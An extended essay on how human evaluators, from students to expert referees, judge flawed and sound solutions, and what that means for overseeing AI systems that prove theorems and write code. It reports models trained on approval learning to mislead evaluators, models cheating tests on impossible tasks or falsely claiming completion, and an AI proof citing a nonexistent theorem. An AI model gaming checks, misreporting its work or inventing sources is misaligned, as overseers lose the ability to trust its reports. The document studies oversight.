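A professional who had blocked move 37 would have rejected a sound solution. To study the opposite mistake, researchers need flawed solutions that look sound and a reliable way to tell that they are flawed. Mathematics provides both, because students write many arguments that look like proofs, and mathematicians can usually agree on where a bad one goes wrong.

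### Four arguments for one theorem

For *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed all eight undergraduates on a proof-writing course at an American university. The students judged four arguments that earlier students had handed in as proofs that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3.

Selden and Selden count one of the four as a proof. Its writer supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that n is either one or two more than a multiple of 3, and squares both:

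(3k + 1)² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1

(3k + 2)² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1

Either way, n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. So n² is a multiple of 3 only if n is too.

Another student argued backwards, writing n as 3m and working out that n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), which is a multiple of 3. The algebra is fine apart from a slip in the last line. But writing n as 3m assumes that n is divisible by 3, which is what the student had to prove. The argument proves the converse, that if n is divisible by 3, so is n².

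One way to expose the mistake is to replace 3 with 4. The theorem is then false, because 2² is divisible by 4 and 2 isn't. The backwards argument can be made just as well for 4, so it can't prove the original theorem either. The remainder argument fails for 4, as it should, because (4k + 2)² is a multiple of 4. The students already knew enough algebra for this test, but an evaluator has to think of trying it.

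At first, the students gave the right verdict in only 15 of their 32 judgements, about as many as they might have got by guessing. They were unsure in nine cases and wrong in eight, each time because they accepted a flawed argument. Four students accepted the backwards argument as a proof and only two rejected it. One said she could "see it better than the rest".

By the end of the interviews, which lasted about an hour, the students were right in 26 of the 32 cases. The interviewer, who also taught their course, never told them which arguments were proofs. She asked questions, explained some conventions, and finally made the students choose if they were still unsure. One student first called the backwards argument a proof. Several questions later, after half a minute of silence, she said she didn't think it was one. All eight students ended up accepting the real proof, so the six remaining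 mistakes were again flawed arguments accepted as proofs.

Being able to do the task helped. Before seeing the arguments, the students tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded. Only those two said that the backwards argument proved the converse. But one of them had made a false start on her own proof, and she then wrongly saw the same mistake in another student's argument, which had different flaws.

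Most of the errors the students noticed were in details, such as using one letter for two different numbers. They rarely commented on whether the whole argument led to the right conclusion. Yet when the interviewer asked how they read proofs, they gave answers that sounded thorough, such as checking that each step followed from the last. An organisation that asks its evaluators how they check work could easily get the same answers from people who miss a backwards argument.

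### What mathematicians catch and what they dispute

Experts do much better. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. All 12 mathematicians rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes. The undergraduates accepted those three in 28 of 54 judgements, although they spent about as long reading as the mathematicians did.

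One of these arguments was a flawed proof of a true claim, that infinitely many primes are one more than a multiple of 4, as 5, 13 and 17 are. It starts from the assumption that there are only finitely many such primes, which can be listed. Multiplying them together and adding 4 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and is not divisible by any of them. The mistake is the next step, that every number with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1, which would mean a prime is missing from the list. But 21 leaves a remainder of 1, and its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave 3. Eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted the argument. The rest of it closely follows Euclid's famous proof that there are infinitely many primes, so a reader who recognises the pattern may not check the one false sentence.

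Inglis and Alcock also tracked where people looked. The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that they were working out the unstated reasons one line followed from another.

These results support choosing evaluators for their task competence, at least when the solutions are short and use ordinary methods. They can't show that experts almost never accept a flawed proof. By the rule of three, 36 correct rejections in a row are compatible with experts missing up to about 8% of such flaws. That estimate also assumes the verdicts were independent, although they concerned only three arguments.

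On the other three arguments, the mathematicians disagreed. They voted 7 to 5 to accept the remainder argument and 7 to 5 to reject a very short one, and they split evenly on one from calculus. In the very short argument, the student goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This follows because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied, but the student doesn't say so. Mathematicians will accept the argument if they find the missing reason obvious, but not if they think it is the whole point of the exercise.

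Weber (2008) had found milder disagreement when eight mathematicians judged the four arguments about divisibility by 3. They were unanimous on two, and one or two dissented on each of the other two.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who accepted it were less confident than those who rejected it. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised, which suggests that they hadn't simply overlooked the problem.

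Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. In the abstract of his seminar talk *Mathematical proof*, the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016) argues that the data don't support such a striking conclusion. The results of a later survey fit a narrower conclusion. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs but disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer.

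If disagreement occurs mostly over unusual arguments, it will matter more for AI systems that use unusual methods. Two overseers may see the same gap, and one will approve the work because she is willing to fill it herself. It makes sense to call her approval wrongful only if the organisation has said how much a solution must spell out.

### Programs that break the usual conventions

The mathematicians were judging familiar kinds of argument. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich tested how skilled readers of programs perform when familiar patterns are missing. They gave student programmers short programs with one line blank and asked them to fill it in. Some of the programs followed the usual conventions, while others worked but broke one.

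In one conventional program, a variable called Max starts at 0, and the program replaces its value whenever it reads a larger number, so the missing symbol is "greater than". In the unconventional version, Max starts at a very large number. The program then only makes sense if it is looking for the smallest number, so the missing symbol is "less than". A programmer who relies on the variable's name will wrongly fill in "greater than".

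Advanced students did much better than beginners on the conventional programs, but hardly better on the unconventional ones. The Max program is simple enough that anyone who follows it line by line with a few numbers can see what it does. Skilled programmers seem to save time by recognising patterns instead, and a misleading pattern takes away most of their advantage.

The experiment shows why an evaluator may not realise that a method is unfamiliar. Someone who sees the name Max and assumes the program finds a maximum doesn't feel lost, and so has no reason to slow down or ask for an explanation. But the participants were filling in a line, not judging a finished program, so the experiment doesn't measure how often evaluators wrongly accept a flawed one.

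AI systems learn to program largely from code that people wrote, so much of what they produce probably follows human conventions. That makes it quicker to read, but a reviewer may also trust the familiar parts, such as a sensible variable name, when the surrounding code doesn't do what they suggest.

### Flaws that nobody looked for

An evaluator can also understand every line of code and still miss a flaw. Suppose a shop's website has a search box, and the code inserts the visitor's text directly into a database command. The search works for everyone who types "shoes", but a visitor who types part of a database command may be able to read other customers' records. An evaluator will miss this flaw if she checks only whether the search box finds shoes, and not what else a visitor could make it do.

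In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues tested how well developers find flaws like this. They hired 30 freelance developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience weren't reliably more accurate or effective.

Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that didn't exist. We would expect this if some reviewers were stricter than others, like evaluator B in the earlier example, who rejected more of everything. An organisation that rewarded reviewers for the number of real flaws they found would partly reward strictness.

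Missed flaws don't all come from a lack of understanding, and different causes need different remedies. Reading more slowly or running the program on a few numbers would help a reviewer with the Max program. Neither would help much with the search box if she tried only ordinary searches. She needs to know that this kind of flaw exists, much as a teacher needs to know that some pupils ignore the decimal point. She may not learn this from years of building websites, because a site with the flaw works normally until someone attacks it.

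Defenders of evaluation recommend asking for a simpler version, but this also helps mainly with code that is hard to follow, and the search box is already simple.

### What training on approval does

In the cases so far, the people who wrote the flawed solutions had no special ability to get them past the evaluator. The students who wrote the false proofs had never met the people who would judge the proofs years later. A language model that developers train on people's approval is different, because the training may teach it to get flawed solutions past evaluators.

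Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. The researchers had a model answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, both before and after the training. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Because the researchers knew which answers were correct, they could count how often people accepted wrong ones.

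After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and by 18 for the programs. The increase was a by-product of a standard method, and nobody had set out to make the model misleading.

The researchers then trained the model only on whether its answers were correct. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test for the problem. This time the model became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the training had not improved the explanations, so people often found them unconvincing and marked the answers "unsure". Wen and colleagues say that training on correctness has fewer side effects. But it requires someone to know the correct answers in advance, and overseers are most needed when nobody knows them.

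The models in this experiment were far weaker than those of 2026, and the evaluators had limited time, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a careful engineer would accept flawed code from a current model. But the experiment shows that training a model on human approval can make the same people worse at spotting errors on the same kind of task.

### Why accuracy on ordinary errors is misleading

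Even a model that improves with training can leave its evaluators with a harder job. Suppose that a reviewer looks at 100 flawed solutions. Eighty have obvious flaws, which she catches 90% of the time, and 20 have subtle flaws, which she catches 10% of the time. She catches 72 of the obvious flaws and 2 of the subtle ones, so her detection rate is 74%. (The numbers are invented.)

Now suppose training removes exactly the flaws she caught, leaving only 8 obvious flaws but 18 subtle ones. If she catches each kind at the same rate as before, she will catch about 7 of the obvious flaws and 2 of the subtle ones.

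| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Share she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 14% |

Her skill hasn't changed. The flaws have.

The size of the drop follows from a short calculation. Let d be the chance that she catches a given flaw, and let D be the average of d over all flaws, so that D is her detection rate before training. A flaw survives a round with probability 1 − d. Her detection rate on the survivors is therefore the average of d(1 − d) divided by the average of 1 − d, which works out as

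D − V/(1 − D)

where V is the variance of d, a measure of how much the flaws differ in how easy they are to catch. In the example, D is 0.74 and V is about 0.10, which gives 0.35. If all flaws were equally easy to catch, V would be zero and her detection rate would stay the same. If she always caught some kinds of flaw and never caught others, it would drop to zero after one round.

The value of training depends heavily on what replaces the flawed solutions she catches. In the table, sound solutions replace them, so training is still worthwhile. She lets through 17 flawed solutions instead of 26, even though she misses a larger share of them. But if the model can't solve the problem, training may only replace obvious flaws with subtle ones. If there are still 100 flawed solutions, with the same mix of flaws as after one round, she will let through about 65. The results of Wen and colleagues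 look more like this second case, since people accepted more wrong answers and the model got no better at the tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that what reviewers approve also shapes people's research, though they think the effect is weaker than it is for AI. They add that AI systems built from the same model and data tend to share errors. A reviewer with a blind spot could then miss the same flaw in hundreds of solutions, and might take the agreement among those solutions as a sign that they were right.

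A common way of testing evaluators is unreliable. An organisation might hide known bugs in some code, find that its engineers catch 80% of them, and assume that they will catch 80% of an AI system's bugs. If the hidden bugs came from people's ordinary mistakes, or from a model before training, the figure will probably be too high. A better test would use solutions from the current model that reviewers approved but a slower, independent check later found to be flawed.

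Impossible tasks offer another test, because anyone who approves a supposed solution must be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task 29% of the time. These figures describe the models' behaviour, so we would also need reviewers' verdicts to know how often people are fooled.

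### Two AI papers that experts rejected

Experts who know a question well can still recognise poor AI work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the main questions of two unpublished papers about AI, but not the papers themselves. They asked it to write its own paper on each question for a leading conference. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would for the conference.

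The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. They criticised unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it had tested its ideas on small datasets it had picked by hand or generated, and had presented weak negative results as important findings. A repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

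The reviewers had great advantages over most overseers, since they had spent months on the same question. The agent's approach was also fairly familiar to them, because the directions it proposed closely resembled their own. Some of the faults were easy to see, too. Both papers broke the conference's length limit, and the AI reviewers that the agent consulted never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision.

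The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Beliefs about authorship can affect judgment even in mathematics. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments that the researchers attributed either to other mathematicians or to undergraduates, and their views of the same argument depended partly on who they thought had written it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the possibility that authors prefer their own approach. They consider the two papers bad enough that neither bias would have changed the outcome, and they released the reviews so that others could judge.

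The experiment used two poor papers and no good ones, so it can't show how well these experts tell sound AI research from flawed research. A reviewer who rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, whose flaws may be harder to see.

Ordinary conference reviewers face a harder task with less preparation. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues add that, judging by the conference's two-committee experiment, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers have already passed this kind of review. In 2025, one of three that the company Sakana submitted to a workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. That same year, another company, Intology, got one into a major language-processing conference after people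 had helped prepare the manuscript.

An acceptance means less when papers are easy to produce, because developers can submit many and mention only the successes. If reviewers wrongly accept one flawed paper in ten, a developer who submits 20 flawed papers has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰), assuming the decisions are independent. Readers would need to know about the other 19 submissions to learn anything about the reviewers or the AI system from that acceptance.

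## How mathematicians have judged AI proofs in 2026

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own work that they have answered, but they haven't yet made the answers public, so an AI system can't look them up. It may find a proof that differs from the contributors' own. The project ran three rounds in 2026, in February, June and October, and since June it has published every solution it graded, including the failures.

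### A first round without referees

*First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions and posted encrypted answers. Anyone had a week to try them, and nobody checked how much people had helped the AI systems. The organisers set no formal grading scheme, so people judged the attempts in an online discussion.

OpenAI entered a model that it was still training. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of the ten answers had a high chance of being correct. Another list from OpenAI left out problem 2 and had only five answers, and mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the six. Expert feedback was evidently not enough to settle within days how many answers were correct.

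The organisers had also tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. These models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but expert reviewers found only two correct. For *RMA* (2026), a paper on AI systems for research mathematics, experts graded answers to the February questions without knowing which system had written them. An answer counted as correct only if every expert assigned to it judged it correct, and as inconclusive if they disagreed.

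### Thirty referees, 39 solutions

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report on the June round in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, to grade the solutions. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams. A harness is software that calls existing models, often many times, to work on a problem. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One harness lost a solution to a server error, which left 39 to grade.

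The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them read each solution, so a referee wrote roughly three or four reports in two days. They knew that AI systems had written the solutions, but not which system had written each one. An editorial board then combined the reports on each solution into a single verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only disagreements about style | 5 |
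| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly rescue | 19 |

The top two verdicts counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions had to ask themselves whether they would trust a specialist's correction without checking it.

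The organisers also told referees to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. This helped separate soundness from taste, unlike the accept-or-reject choice given to the air traffic controllers. On problem 9, three systems found three different formulas, all different from the contributors' own. The referees called one a bit contrived and the other two slightly unnatural, but passed all three.

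### An unfamiliar proof that referees accepted

Problem 5 concerned a quantity that spreads like heat, is disturbed by random noise, and gets an extra push wherever it equals zero. The question was whether it could have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Standard methods fail because the push is too irregular. The contributors needed four or five weeks and a team with the right mix of expertise to prove that there is at most one.

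ProofCouncil, a harness led from ETH Zürich, proved it differently. It used a known tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to show that the extra push has only a limited effect. From there it followed a classical route, and along the way it established a stronger result than the contributors had. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and its novelty impressed them.

The referees did better than the few mathematicians who called a sound method wrong when judging children's multiplication. This may be partly because a proof is supposed to state its reasons, while a child writes down a few digits and leaves the reasons out. The referees were also specialists in that branch of mathematics, and the method was a new combination of tools that people in the field could recognise.

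Reviewers had to work to accept some unfamiliar steps. One reviewer of a solution to problem 2 found a step unclear until further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a textbook formula in linear algebra. Another solution to the same problem built a surprising shape out of six triangles and included no diagram. It impressed both reviewers, but only after they had worked out how it fit together. A reviewer with less time could easily have mistaken either passage for an error.

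### Flaws in the hardest step

The rejected solutions often had the same flaw. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems tended to handle routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain it. An evaluator who checked a few lines at random would mostly find correct ones.

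On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was almost the same as the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed this, but someone who checked only the reasoning would have found that the conclusion followed from the invented theorem.

ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 contained a subtler mistake. The proof needed a property to hold from every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees this only for "almost every" one. In mathematics, "almost every" allows exceptions that have zero probability, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly ½. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem, and all three referees rejected the solution. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have struggled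 to pinpoint the error.

Referees disagreed more about how serious a gap was than about whether it existed. One solution to problem 8 relied on a statement that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the statement was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often referees disagreed. To test automatic proof checkers, the researchers excluded one error-prone system's solutions and, from the rest, kept only those on which the referees agreed. This left 16 of about 30 solutions, of which 13 were flawed and 3 were correct. Some disagreements were minor. For one solution to problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other chose "minor revisions", mostly because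 of the wording.

We can't tell from the June results how often the referees were wrong, because there are no more reliable verdicts to compare with theirs. A rejection is fairly easy to trust when the referee names a false step or gives a counterexample, but a pass is harder to trust because it means two or three people looked for a serious error and didn't find one. One referee who called a solution to problem 6 essentially flawless also warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

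### Penalties for wrong proofs

The third round took place in October, with ten new problems and another 30 reviewers, who met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the scale for correctness ran from −1 to 1, with zero for declining to answer, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct.

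Negative scores penalize a system for wasting a referee's time. If a correct proof scores 1 and a hopeless one −1, a system gains on average only by submitting proofs that are more likely right than wrong. Siege, a system from Anthropic, withheld five of its ten answers, and three of the five it submitted passed.

First Proof (2026) published the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, now running mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. (First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic.) *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against pooling the June and October results because both the problems and the scoring changed. It adds that a proof with minor errors can still pass.

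The writing improved less than the mathematics. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations. Proofs from better systems may therefore contain fewer errors but still be hard for referees to read.

### What the Lean proof checker checks

First Proof limited the contributors' own proofs to 12 pages. For much longer proofs, mathematicians increasingly rely on formal verification, in which a computer checks that every step follows from stated rules. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check in this way. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks each inference and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of formalised mathematics.

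The kernel cannot check whether the statement typed is the one the writer meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that n is divisible by 3 whenever n² is, but types the converse by mistake. The kernel will accept a correct proof of the converse, so the backwards argument that fooled four undergraduates would pass its check.

Other slips are harder to see. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it means on paper. A theorem can also rest on assumptions that contradict each other. For example, anything can be proved about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, because there aren't any. The writer may also have added the desired result as an axiom, but this is easier to catch because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

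People therefore have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem. If there is also a written proof, someone has to compare it with the code, because the kernel never processes the text.

### Navier–Stokes: a paper and a program that didn't match

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof that smooth flows always stay smooth, or that they can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that they can break down. OpenAI reports that its AI agents found the argument after about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

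Mathematicians believed the result but had trouble understanding the 166-page paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans", though he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a statement on 11 September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

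On 6 October, a team led from the University of Cambridge published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026), which compares the written proof with the Lean proof and shows that they do not correspond. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it.

The mismatch probably does not invalidate the solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that, about two months after the announcement, Hansen thought the code did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the kernel checked a proof that no paper explains, and readers of the paper are studying a different one that it never checked.

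Hansen also proves that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the prose can be ambiguous. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works on every text, but people can still check a particular one, as his team did.

Mathematicians have also questioned whether OpenAI chose the right statement to prove. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes OpenAI as saying it proved versions C and D of the official problem, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because the dispute is about which theorem people wanted proved.

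### Hundreds of proofs, and one that outsiders can't read

Also on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that an unreleased model produced them after trying about 4,000 problems. OpenAI has since withdrawn three, all from the group without Lean proofs. Referees working at the pace of First Proof's June meeting would need 18 or 19 two-day meetings to grade all 722, even if every manuscript were as short as the ones read in June.

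The release includes a result on the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The conjecture predicts which geometric features of shapes defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Thezvi ranks the result among the most significant in the release but calls it very abstract, and few people have the background to referee it.

Outsiders know far less about OpenAI's claim on Yang–Mills theory, which underpins physicists' understanding of the universe. The prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense and has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it,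 and had not released it by early November.

Hindustan Times points out that many physicists already assume the theory is sound because its predictions match real data. This agreement supports the conclusion but not the proof, which could still contain a fatal error. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress.

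### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the primes are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

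Alpöge released the proof as Lean code instead of a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. No person could read all of it, so the checks focused on what the software could confirm and on the short part that people could judge.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compiled every file. He also ran the proof through checkers written independently of Lean's own kernel, which reduces the risk that a bug in one program led it to accept a false step. One of them, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. The main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof did not assume the hypothesis.

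The wording of the theorem was unusually easy to check. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, written by people without this proof in mind. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. (The function has no ordinary value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one.) A number theorist can compare this with the textbook version in a few minutes, though whether the two match also depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

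International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. On 21 November, a day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

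By early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

### Knowing, following and reusing

In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that when someone hands him a proof, he usually has to read it, follow it and decide whether he believes every line. By the end, he said, he should understand why the result is true. With the Riemann proof, he was ready to say that the hypothesis had been solved but not that he understood the solution.

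Alpöge, who directed the research, is in a similar position. He says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages and that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. In this case, experts have very good reasons to believe a result without being able to follow the method.

In August, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used Lean to verify an AI-written proof about related fluid equations. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports that Buckmaster called the text "the most horrendous" he had seen and planned to rewrite it. Rewriting it could not make the result more certain, but other people would need the new version to learn the method.

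A reader can also check each line of a proof and still not know which idea made it work or which other problems that idea might solve. On problem 6 in June, all three referees confirmed that ChatGPT's proof was correct and complete. One of them wrote that it followed the same general strategy as the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

Problem 2 illustrates how much a reusable method can help. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had earlier settled a question about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width, which had been open for almost 50 years and which he had worked on, on and off, for about four. For Problem 2, he wrote a variant that nobody could solve just by quoting his theorem. He estimated that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three AI systems solved it,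 all by adapting his published argument.

If Schwartz had published only a certificate that his theorem was true, it would not have helped much with the variant. For other purposes, a certificate is enough. Number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without following Alpöge's proof.

Experts can also find a useful method in a proof that fails. On problem 10, one referee judged ProofCouncil's approach correct but thought an expert would need two days to a week to fix the write-up. Lean would not have accepted the argument with its gaps, so an overseer who relied on Lean alone would have discarded a good idea.

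### Why other tasks are harder to judge

Mathematics is a favourable case because the kernel can confirm a result without anyone understanding the method, and few other tasks have a checker like it. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, and mathematicians had agreed on that statement long before anyone had a proof. Software rarely comes with an agreed statement of what it must do, as in Wentworth's example of the outsourced app. A hospital that orders dosing software has no such statement of what "safe for every patient" means.

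Mathematicians can also wait, because a theorem does no harm while experts spend two years trying to understand it. An engineer may have to decide the same day whether to merge a change.

Many tasks also depend on facts about the world that no proof checker can verify. Reviewers rejected two AI research papers by an agent that had chosen its data poorly, and proving every equation in Lean would not have fixed that choice.

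## The view that tools, assistants and training can make up the difference

Few tasks have a checker like Lean, but evaluators can usually get some help. A third view is that what they can judge with help matters more than what they know on their own. A reviewer who would never have found a flaw in a long program may recognise it once an assistant points to the right line. If help usually works like this, organisations could keep choosing evaluators for their ability to do the task, and use tools, assistants and training to make up for what they lack.

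Researchers have tried four main kinds of help, and each leaves the evaluator with something to judge.

| Help | What the evaluator receives | What she must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Display | A picture of the limits that every sound solution must respect | Whether the picture is accurate and the solution stays within the limits |
| AI critic | A list of possible flaws | Whether each flaw is real, and whether the critic missed any |
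| Debate | Arguments from two AI systems for opposite answers | Who is right about the point in dispute |
| Training | Practice with methods and errors that were new to her | The whole solution, but with more knowledge |

### Testing help on people who know less than experts

Researchers can use a design called sandwiching to measure whether help works. The participants know less about a subject than the AI system does, and a group of experts knows more. The participants try to find the right answers with the AI system's help, and the researchers use the experts' answers only to score the participants' answers. The result gives some idea of how today's experts might cope with AI systems that know more than they do.

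In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into that answer.

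The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its answers without reading them would have done about as well as people who did roughly 16 hours of research.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research, though less so than in its right ones. Many took finding nothing against an answer as evidence for it, which is reasonable only if their search would probably have found any problem that existed. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that, on average, 39% of the suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer. To choose the useful suggestions, participants needed some of the knowledge that the lists were supposed to replace.

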